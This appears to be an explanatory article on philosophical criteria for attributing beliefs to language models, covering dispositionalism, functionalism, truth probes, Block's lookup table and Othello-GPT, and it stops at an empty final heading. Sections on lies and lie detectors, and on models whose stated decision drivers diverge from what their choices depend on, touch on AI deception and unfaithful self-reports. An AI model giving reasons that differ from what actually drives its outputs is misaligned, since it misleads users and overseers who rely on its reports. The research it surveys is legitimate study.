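# Philosophical criteria for attributing beliefs to language models

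## Belief, assertion and stored information

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of their output consists of statements, such as "these two drugs interact" or "the train leaves at nine". When a person makes such a statement, listeners usually assume that the person believes it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the same goes for a language model, and about what would have to be true of a model for it to believe anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys positions ranging from the view that talk of a model's beliefs is a category error to the view that everyday ways of attributing beliefs apply to models much as they do to people. Some of the disagreement concerns how the models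 work, so a rough account of that comes first.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers that each recompute them. Part of this computation, called attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it. The numbers a model computes internally while processing a text are its activations. From the last layer's activation at the last token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. Software then picks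 a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer.

The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they have the model predict each next token in passages from websites, books and other sources, and adjust the weights to raise the probability it gives the actual next token. Training on trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers adjust the weights further, using example conversations and then answers that people have ranked, to favor helpful, honest and harmless outputs. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before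 answering.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It may hold the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents found by a search. A model therefore has two sources of information, its weights and its context window. Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, its software has usually put a record of that conversation back into the window.

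Some skeptics conclude from this description that a system that only predicts tokens cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does, and it leaves out later training, which has other objectives. Herrmann and Levinstein draw a comparison with humans, who evolved under selection for genetic fitness and came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a byproduct. The comparison shows that citing the training objective cannot settle whether models have beliefs, though it does not show that they do.

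### Belief, credence, report and acceptance

In philosophy, belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that most beliefs are ordinary (that one has a head, that a mug is on the desk) and that a person has few of them in mind at any moment. The object of a belief is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" give the same belief in two languages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that someone who believes a claim typically tends to act as if it were true. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one in it. The next three sections compare accounts of belief as a pattern of dispositions, as an internal state with certain causes and effects, and as whatever the best rational interpretation of a system's behavior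 assigns to it.

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. The standard way to interpret this number is as a betting price. If Jessie thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75, and she should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A high credence does not guarantee belief. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the question as open, while believing other things with less confidence.

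A model's token probabilities are not credences. Suppose that after "The restaurant is" a model gives "open" a probability of 0.3, "closed" 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.6 over words like "located" and "on". This does not mean the model has a credence of 0.3 that the restaurant is open, since most of the remainder went to continuations that have no bearing on the question. Comparing only "open" with "closed" gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, but this ignores "shut" and "serving until ten", and it still measures which word tends to follow in text of this sort. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Keeling and Street that credences cannot be derived from output probabilities, because the probability of a string of tokens is different from confidence in a proposition. Bets are not much help in measuring credences either, because a model cannot collect its winnings, and Herrmann and Levinstein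 doubt that it would care about them.

Stating something is different from believing it. An actor who says "The king is dead" on stage does not believe it. But someone who asserts a sentence in their own voice vouches that they believe it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd although both halves may be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on sentences of this form. In one version, a speaker named Robin sincerely states "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". In the other, she reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment. The models answered that her words made sense more often in the reading-aloud version, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not.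 So most of the models separate asserting from reciting when they judge somebody else's speech. This is not evidence that their own outputs are assertions, and Zheng and colleagues found signs that the models applied a remembered rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin believed.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations on both sides. *AI assertion* holds that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. On this view, models with pretraining alone fail the first requirement. The neutral term "report" avoids prejudging the dispute. Here it means an output in which a model states that something is so, or how probable it is, regardless of what produced the output.

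To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer who privately thinks her client guilty accepts his innocence in court and builds her case on it, but at home she may make no use of it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that this kind of acceptance depends on context and is neither belief nor mere pretence. Someone can also believe a proposition without accepting it. For example, they may believe that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be serious, not accept that it is until they have checked.

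A system can store information without believing it. A printed encyclopedia contains the sentence "Tripoli is a city in Libya", but the book does not take anything to be true, and nothing happens if two of its entries contradict each other. A model's weights and activations hold a great deal of information, and some of it may be like this. Millière and Buckner distinguish such information from representation using two conditions that many theories of mental representation share. An internal state must reliably carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information in what it goes on to do. Information that meets only the first condition plays no part in producing the output.

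### The Mill Road bridge

Suppose a traveler asks a language-model assistant for the quickest way to the station, and it outputs "The Mill Road bridge is closed." The assistant may believe that the bridge is closed. It may be repeating a notice that a search added to its context window, or playing a part in a flood story the traveler had requested. It may accept, for planning purposes, that the bridge is closed, as a cautious driver does when unsure whether a road is open. Or "closed" may just be a likely word after "The Mill Road bridge is" in writing about travel.

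The sentence fits all of these, so we have to look at what else the assistant does. If it believes that the bridge is closed, it should also plan routes around the bridge, warn the traveler about the bus that normally crosses it, and give the same answer when asked in French. It should also change its answer when given good evidence, such as a newer notice that the bridge has reopened. An assistant that merely repeats a notice might report the closure and then send the traveler across the bridge anyway. Given two conflicting notices, it might copy whichever came last, regardless of their dates. Deleting the notice to see whether the assistant stops reporting the closure is a weaker test than it seems, because a person who learned of the closure from a notice would not believe in it either if they had never read the notice.

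If the assistant is playing a part, it should stop saying the bridge is closed once the traveler drops the story and asks for real directions. If it is only producing a likely continuation, its answer will tend to depend on wording. This is probably the case if it calls an invented bridge closed just as readily, or changes its answer when the traveler rephrases the question. Acceptance is the hardest to tell from belief, because an assistant that accepts the closure will also plan around it. The difference should show outside the task, for instance if the traveler asks how likely the closure is and the assistant says the chances are about even. "Uniformity across subjects and contexts" describes experiments that try to separate acceptance from belief.

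None of this behavior is decisive, because behavior also depends on desires and other beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that the umbrella will keep them dry. Similarly, an assistant that believes the bridge is closed to cars may sensibly send a cyclist over it. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors for language models, acknowledges that several different states of belief may produce identical behavior. It also warns that a test can alter the belief it is supposed to verify, for example by supplying part of the answer, as a question that begins "Since the bridge is closed" does.

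### Looking inside with a probe

Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly. A probe is a separate, usually simple, classifier that they train to read some property off those activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how to build one for truth. One collects statements with known truth values ("Tripoli is a city in Libya", "Rome is the name of a country"), runs each through the model and records the activation at the last token, where information from all the earlier tokens can arrive. The probe receives these numbers and never the sentence. In a common and very simple form it computes

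p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. If this works, w marks a truth direction, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. Researchers then test the probe on statements that played no part in its training, ideally about other subjects.

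Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because, in 2024, they judged the behavior of language models too limited to reveal much. That reason is weaker now that developers connect models to search tools, databases and other software. An assistant that can buy tickets, for example, gives researchers more behavior to study than one that only answers questions. Their other reason, that researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model they have access to, still holds.

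Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a brain scan used to tell whether a person believes a claim. To read such a scan, a researcher must already know which patterns go with believing. With people, the researcher can find out by asking, but it is doubtful whether a model's answers can be trusted. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model asked about its beliefs need not consult anything inside itself; it only has to answer in a way that accords with its training. Researchers therefore take the labels for a truth probe from facts about the world, and these labels differ from the model's beliefs wherever the model is mistaken. If a model believes that a bridge is closed when it is open, a probe can match the label only by missing the belief.

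Other properties can correlate with truth in a given set of sentences. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on a 2023 model classified about four in five scientific statements correctly, but did worse than chance on negated versions. The probes had probably detected some feature that correlated with truth only in the training sentences.

For these reasons, researchers need a prior view of what belief is to interpret either a probe's reading or a behavioral test. A researcher who thinks belief is a pattern of dispositions will count the detour around the bridge as part of the belief, while one who thinks it is an internal state will count the detour as a sign of the belief and want to know what produced it.

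A model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun will state the opposite when a user asks it to play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models historical characters to play and used truth probes to score claims that were common in the character's day and are now known to be false. Instructions in the context window alone made a large model answer in character every time the researchers asked about its identity, but the probe readings changed little. Further training on 300 in-character exchanges per character raised the false claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. One natural reading is that the model's beliefs stayed mostly the same while its statements changed. Sturgeon and colleagues do not conclude this, because they use "belief" as shorthand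 for what their probes and behavioral tests measure, and they allow that the probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### Errors and lies

Lying shows most clearly why it matters in practice whether a language model has beliefs. Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. The most common definition, according to an earlier version of that entry, requires the speaker to believe the statement is false but does not require it to be false. Suppose an assistant tells a traveler that a bridge is closed. If the bridge is open but the assistant believes it is closed, the report is an honest mistake. If the assistant believes the bridge is open and says otherwise to mislead the traveler, it is lying on this definition, even if the bridge closed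 an hour earlier without its knowledge. If the assistant has no belief about the bridge, the report can be neither a lie nor an honest mistake.

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have to distinguish what a model believes from what it says. *Did you lie?* argues that they must establish what a model believes before they can count a false statement as a lie rather than as error or uncertainty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the more modest goal of detecting known falsehoods, but still defines these as statements of the opposite of what the model believes. The MASK benchmark, a test of honesty in language models, likewise compares a model's statements with what it supposedly believes.

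The remedies differ too, because a better source of information on road closures would help an operator whose assistant is mistaken about the bridge, but not one whose assistant has the right information and misleads travelers anyway. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar worry about models that interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. Race or gender could influence such a model's recommendation while the model gives different reasons for it, and an employer who reads only those reasons would have no good way to tell.

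## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to act or respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile, for example, if it tends to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. According to dispositionalism, believing something means having a certain pattern of such tendencies, whatever produces them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel set out a well-known version in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), drawing on Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work. He has since applied it to language models and robots.

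### Matching a stereotype

On Schwitzgebel's account, each belief has a stereotype, which is the set of dispositions people ordinarily regard as characteristic of someone who holds it. In *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013), he says that a person has the belief if their dispositions match the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

The stereotype contains three kinds of disposition. Suppose a traveler believes that the Mill Road bridge is closed. Her behavioral dispositions include a tendency to take another road to the station. Her cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states. For example, if she learns that the number 9 bus crosses the bridge, she will tend to conclude that it will be diverted. Her phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise if she sees a car driving across.

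Nobody could write out the whole stereotype. Each disposition holds only if other things are equal, and in unusual circumstances the belief can lead to the opposite behavior. If the traveler wants to photograph the bridge without traffic, she will head straight for it because she believes it is closed. Schwitzgebel counts tendencies like this as part of the belief and thinks ordinary speakers can recognize new ones as they come up.

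He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert has a brain that makes her talkative and sociable, but being an extravert consists in acting, thinking and feeling as extraverts do. Someone with all the same tendencies but a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

Since a match can be partial, the account allows for in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. Moore (2023), who rejects the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, identifies these cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for it. For example, a resident who read about the bridge closure months ago might say at once that the bridge is closed if a friend mentions it, but often forget this when she plans a trip herself and route it over Mill Road. A yes or no answer to whether she believes the bridge is closed seems to leave something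 out. The dispositionalist can instead describe which tendencies she has and which she lacks. Her condition also differs from a credence of 0.5. Someone who thinks the chances are even would hedge fairly steadily, while the resident is sure of the closure in one situation and acts as if it had never happened in another.

### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel calls his view a form of superficialism. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines this as the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on "superficial" facts, meaning facts of a readily observed kind. A strict behaviorist counts only facts about outward behavior. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience and cognitive dispositions, but not brain states or the low-level organization of the mind. A probe of the sort described in the previous section measures facts that he considers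 deep. On his view, the probe's result could be evidence of a model's dispositions, but it could not show that the model believes something if the model lacked those dispositions.

Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose internal organization is as different from ours as possible. When it sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, it recoils and says in its own language that they are hideous. It would not buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but would not say so of a creature built like a human that had none of these tendencies. He also argues on practical grounds that people care what a friend believes because they want to know what she will do, feel and conclude, and that her internal organization interests them only to the extent that it affects these things.

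Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the internal machinery. Schwitzgebel replies that such a description would cover only humans or mammals, and that we need an account that could also apply to aliens and machines. His reply works against definitions tied closely to the human brain, but less well against definitions that require only some general feature of the machinery. Ned Block's objection, discussed below, relies on such a feature.

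### Language models and robots

On a strict reading of Schwitzgebel's account, whether a model believes anything depends partly on whether it has conscious experiences. Most scientists currently think that AI systems have no such experiences, but he expects that agreement to break down and the dispute to last a long time. He therefore introduces a second concept, belief*, which requires only behavioral dispositions and cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behavior. To believe* that Paris is the capital of France, a language model should consistently say so when asked, often mention it where relevant, rarely deny it or claim not to know, and draw the obvious conclusions from it. These tendencies should be fairly stable unless the model receives contrary evidence.

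In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the elements in order, and then ended with cobalt, which is correct. But he thought models were consistent enough about widely known facts, such as the capital of France, to have beliefs* about those. Developers have released much stronger models since, so his examples show little about current ones. His practice of judging each proposition separately, by a standard that depends on the purpose at hand, still applies. For example, a travel company might reasonably require a model to be more consistent about bridge closures than about breakfast preferences.

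This way of talking is hard to avoid with robots. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left a client's pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. At pill time, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. Saying that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer explains why it went there. He expects that people will drop the asterisk in such cases and that the word "believe" will eventually change its meaning.

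In the present sense of "belief", a robot or model without conscious experience would be at best an in-between case of a believer, however well it behaved. Its behavior would be just as predictable, since belief* already covers everything it says and does, but it would lack the experiences that go with believing, such as feeling confident or surprised. An assistant that outputs "I'm surprised to hear the bridge is open" has shown a verbal disposition. This is evidence that it feels surprise only if there is some independent reason to think it has experiences at all.

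### Dispositions without experience

Many dispositionalists leave experience out of their definition of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such views narrow dispositionalism and views like Schwitzgebel's wide. Their main example of a narrow view is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's, on which someone believes p if they are inclined to act in ways that would probably get them what they want if p and their other beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief in the same way, so an interpreter has to work out both together. For example, an assistant that sends travelers toward a closed bridge may not believe the bridge is closed, or it may believe this and want to delay them.

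Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the narrow view to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent stored its observations as English sentences and used a language model to plan its day from them. One agent, whose goal was to organize a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable narrow theory implies that such agents have beliefs and desires.

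They also say that, on Stalnaker's theory, a simple program that learns by trial and error could count as having beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. If the standard is that low, their conclusion about language agents is less striking than it sounds, because meeting the standard tells us little about how much a system's beliefs resemble a person's.

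Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree with Schwitzgebel about whether belief requires conscious experience. They argue that if aliens visited Earth, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They also doubt that Schwitzgebel has given a good reason for including experience. He later defended including it on the grounds that people want to know what others privately think, and that someone who says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite is a poor example of someone who believes what they say. This is a good reason to count contrary experiences against a belief, but a weaker reason to require experiences from a system that may have none. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about such systems probably differ.

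### Block's lookup table

Block, a philosopher of mind, argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no set of behavioral dispositions is enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. If he is right, no such set is enough for belief either, at least if believing requires some capacity for thought. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. In principle, programmers could list every one in which one party replies sensibly throughout. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
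2. A machine could store this list and do nothing but search it. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It then does the same for the conversation so far. It would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, and so would have the conversational dispositions of a thinking person.
3. The machine does not think. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of all its replies beforehand.
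4. Therefore, having the dispositions of a thinking person is not enough for thinking, and it matters how a system produces its behavior.

If Aunt Bertha believes that the Mill Road bridge is closed, Block's machine will report the closure, suggest a sensible detour, and change its answer when told that the bridge has reopened. Block argues that the same design would work for a robot with a body, because an intelligent being could have sense organs that deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time. He does not require thinking beings to work as humans do, and would count Martians with quite different minds as intelligent. But he would deny intelligence to a computer that copied a person's behavior by calculating the motion of every particle in their body, and he doubts that all such unintelligent imitators share one kind of processing.

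A dispositionalist can accept that the machine believes things. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviorists are committed to this answer, since on their view a being made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always behaved like a believer. The reply is consistent, but it loses the support of ordinary intuitions, on which Schwitzgebel's own case for superficialism partly rests. His full account also allows the reply that the machine presumably has no experiences and so is at most an in-between case. Narrow dispositionalists cannot give this reply. The machine also seems to qualify for belief*, because its place in the list affects its later replies just as a conclusion it had drawn would.

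Another reply denies that the machine has the right dispositions. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a response to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, the example does not refute behaviorism.

To illustrate how large the list of possible conversations would be, Block picks an admittedly arbitrary figure of 10^15 for the number of meaningful 20-word English sentences. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system produce sensible replies without letting the search grow in this way. Block answers that this is already a condition on internal processing, so adding it concedes his point. He seems to be right, but the concession is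 small, and a dispositionalist might be willing to make it.

Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible, not buildable. For the same reason, his example does not show that actual language models lack beliefs. A model with trillions of weights could not store anything like 10^1500 conversations, and it can respond to texts that nobody has written before, so it must compute most of its replies.

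But models do memorize some text. Block also describes a more modest machine that combines a small stock of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" taken from a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program picked out words like "father" and returned stock questions about them. Such a machine could pass a short test made up of familiar questions. A model's answer that Paris is the capital of France is therefore weak evidence of a belief, because the training text contains that sentence many times. A plan that leaves out Paris for a traveler who wants to see France but avoid the capital is better evidence, especially if the request combines details that are unlikely to have appeared together in the training text.

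### What models choose and what they say mattered

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested one part of such a pattern. They had language models choose between two options, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. In one theme, the model chose the better of two drugs for patients over five years, based on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other themes concerned public policies and software. The model named its choice and the single attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each in one version that reasoned more before answering and one that reasoned less or not at all.

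To find out which attributes the choices themselves depended on, they fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers on 400 problems per theme:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

P is the probability that the model chooses option A. Each d is the difference between A's rating and B's on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each b is that attribute's weight in the model's choices. In an invented example, the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.5 for adherence, 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for durability, and the intercept b₀ is 0. Drug A is one step better than drug B on efficacy, equal on adherence, two steps worse on safety and one step worse on durability. The contributions are +1.5, 0, −2.0 and −0.8, which sum to −1.3, so P is about 0.21 and the regression predicts B. Safety contributes most toward B, so it is the revealed driver of the choice. If the model chooses B and says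 that durability mattered most, its report doesn't match its choices.

On 100 new problems per theme, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, so the models gave some attributes more weight than others, and these priorities carried over to new cases. In 61.0% of responses, the attribute a model named matched the one that the regression identified as driving its choices. Freedman and Toni also ran two control versions that replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of responses, so they were not picking attributes at random.

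The 80.4% and 61.0% figures are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not show how much worse the reports are than the choices. Guessing would get half of the choices right but only a quarter of the attributes. The regression also predicted the wrong option about a fifth of the time. In those cases, its driver is an attribute that favors the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. Freedman and Toni also calculated drivers for the options the models had chosen. Disagreement was then 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the two strongest attributes were closest, and 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute clearly stood out. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from near-ties, in which there may be no good answer to which attribute mattered most.

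Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as driving its choice differed from the one the regression identified. When Freedman and Toni removed the ratings for the attribute the regression identified, the model changed its choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% when they removed the ratings for the attribute it had named. In these cases the regression was usually a better guide than the model's report to what the choice depended on, although the reported attribute often mattered too.

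A dispositionalist can count both the tendency to choose by safety and the tendency to name durability when asked as dispositions of the model, without treating one as the belief and the other as merely a sign of it. The stereotype for believing that safety matters most includes both choosing by safety and naming it, so a model that does only one of these is an in-between case. A dispositionalist therefore need not conclude that the model secretly believes safety matters most and misreports this. Someone who wants to predict either the model's choices or its explanations should rely on its past behavior of the same kind.

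Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of superficial belief, limited to the kind of decision they studied. Even for those decisions, repeated answers were not very consistent. When Freedman and Toni reordered the attributes, swapped the labels A and B, or repeated the question unchanged, two answers to the same problem matched about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. A priority among attributes is also closer to a preference than to an ordinary factual belief, such as believing that a bridge is closed, so the experiment would have to be adapted to test such beliefs.

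### Sampling the pattern

On this account, no single question can establish that a model believes something, because each answer shows only one of the dispositions that make up the belief. The earlier checks on the Mill Road assistant, such as rewording the question or asking for a route, each test one more. A researcher should also add requests that combine facts in ways the training text is unlikely to contain, and vary the user's goal, since a user who wants to photograph an empty bridge should get the opposite advice from one who wants to drive across. The assistant should also keep its answer when a user insists without evidence that the bridge is open.

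The result would show where the assistant acts as if it believes the bridge is closed and where it does not. If it reports the closure every time but avoids the bridge in only half of its routes, the researcher should record both figures. Averaging them would hide that a driver can trust its answers about the bridge but not its directions.

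## Belief as an internal state with a certain role

Functionalists hold that an internal state is a belief because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other internal states. Similarly, a thermostat is anything that turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm, whether it uses a metal strip or a microchip. Like dispositionalists, functionalists care about behavior, but they also have a requirement about what produces it, so they can use a probe to look for the belief itself.

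### Lewis's method

In the early 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis proposed defining mental states by their roles. He starts with common-sense statements about them, such as that people tend to believe what they see and to do what they believe will get them what they want. He then joins these statements into one long sentence and replaces every mental term, including "belief", with a variable. The result is the claim that some states stand in all these relations to each other, to evidence and to behavior. Belief is whatever state the variable that replaced "belief" stands for.

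Lewis compared this to a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, that X had once been the victim's partner, and other such details. The detective names nobody, but listeners can work out who X is by finding the person who fits the story.

For the Mill Road bridge, let x stand for the belief that the bridge is closed, b for the belief that the number 9 bus crosses it, g for the goal of reaching the station quickly, and d for the belief that the number 9 will be diverted. A short version of the schema is that there are states x, b, g and d such that:

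1. Reading a closure notice or seeing barriers across the road tends to produce x, and learning that the bridge has reopened tends to remove it.
2. Reading a map of the number 9's route tends to produce b.
3. x and b together tend to produce d.
4. x and g together tend to produce a route that avoids the bridge, and d and g together tend to produce a decision to take another bus.

If T abbreviates the whole list, the schema is ∃x ∃b ∃g ∃d T(x, b, g, d). The first two lines give the inputs, the third gives an inference, and the fourth gives the resulting actions. Although b, g and d are also mental states, the definition is not circular, because it defines all four at once by their places in the same pattern.

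A satellite navigation device comes close to satisfying this list. When a traffic bulletin sets a "closed" flag on the bridge, the device combines the flag with a destination and plots a detour. Yet few people would say that it believes much. A full version of the schema would contain many more lines, such as how the belief affects conversation, surprise and plans for next week, and the device would fail most of them. Lewis did not require a perfect fit, so people can disagree about how many lines a state must satisfy. The schema does not specify what the state is made of, so neurons could fill x's place in the traveler and a pattern of activations could fill it in an assistant. Block's lookup table arguably has nothing that fills it, because each reply is a separate entry.

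The requirement that beliefs respond to evidence causes a problem for language models, because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person has a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that models do respond to evidence in the context window. An assistant whose training text described a bridge as closed can read a notice of its reopening and answer accordingly for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the old weights. They therefore allow that models might have beliefs only while processing a text, and that the information in the weights is something less than belief.

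### Othello-GPT and five conditions on representation

Representationalism is a more specific view of the same kind, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. It holds that to believe that the bridge is closed, a system must have an internal state that represents the bridge as closed and plays the right causal role. Such a state has truth conditions, so it is accurate if the bridge is closed and inaccurate otherwise. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories and argue that language models satisfy each one.

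Their main example is a model that plays the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of their own, and the trapped discs then change color, so which moves are legal depends on the whole board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the rules or any picture of a board, but the model learned to give legal moves high probability. This is an early result, and the model is tiny compared with those behind current chatbots.

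The first condition is that the internal state carries information about what it represents. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more likely. Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

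This does not show that the model uses the information. The list of moves determines the board, so a probe that had learned the rules of Othello in its own training could compute the board from activations that recorded only the moves. The second condition, causal efficacy, therefore requires that the state affect what the system does. Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the model's computation so that the probes would read a square differently, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This happened even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, for which the model could not have memorized an answer.

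The third condition, also from Fodor, is that representations affect behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT's performance on unfamiliar games is some evidence that it meets this condition. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When researchers trained the model without any games that began with one of these moves, it did just as well on those games as on the rest.

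Millière and Buckner later reported, however, that Othello-GPT appears to rely on many narrow rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent procedure. They also found no evidence that it uses its board representation to try out sequences of future moves. Of the five conditions, Othello-GPT meets this one least well. A chess player who knows where the pieces are can use that knowledge to plan, explain a mistake or set up the same position on another board, whereas Othello-GPT uses its board representation only to predict the next move.

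The fourth condition is that relations among the internal states match relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. In Othello-GPT, the geometry of the activations corresponds to the layout of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a larger model trained only on text, grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labeled with the 1's direction. After examples that covered only north and east, the model could also label positions to the south and west, which suggests that it had learned how the four directions relate to each other. But a match in structure cannot by itself determine what a state represents. An Othello board has the same structure when turned upside down, so a state that matches one corner matches the opposite corner equally well.

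The last condition concerns the state's history. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever evolution or a similar process selected it to track. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states survived because they helped toads catch flies. The theories can therefore count it as a mistake when a pebble triggers such a state, because the state was selected to detect prey. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a comparable way, by keeping changes that reduce prediction error. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not.

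A harder question is what training selects the states for. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's doubt that learning to predict tokens can give states the function of tracking anything outside text. Mollo and Millière answer that posttraining can supply this function, since it favors factually accurate answers. This reply is plausible for an assistant whose developers rewarded correct answers. It is weaker where the people ranking the answers could not check the facts, because training would then favor whatever sounded accurate to them.

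Together, the results are good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. It is less certain that they apply to ordinary language models, because the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas the text a model reads about Mill Road does not determine whether the bridge is closed. A notice may be outdated or wrong, so a state that summarizes the notices may differ from one that tracks the bridge.

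### Representation without belief

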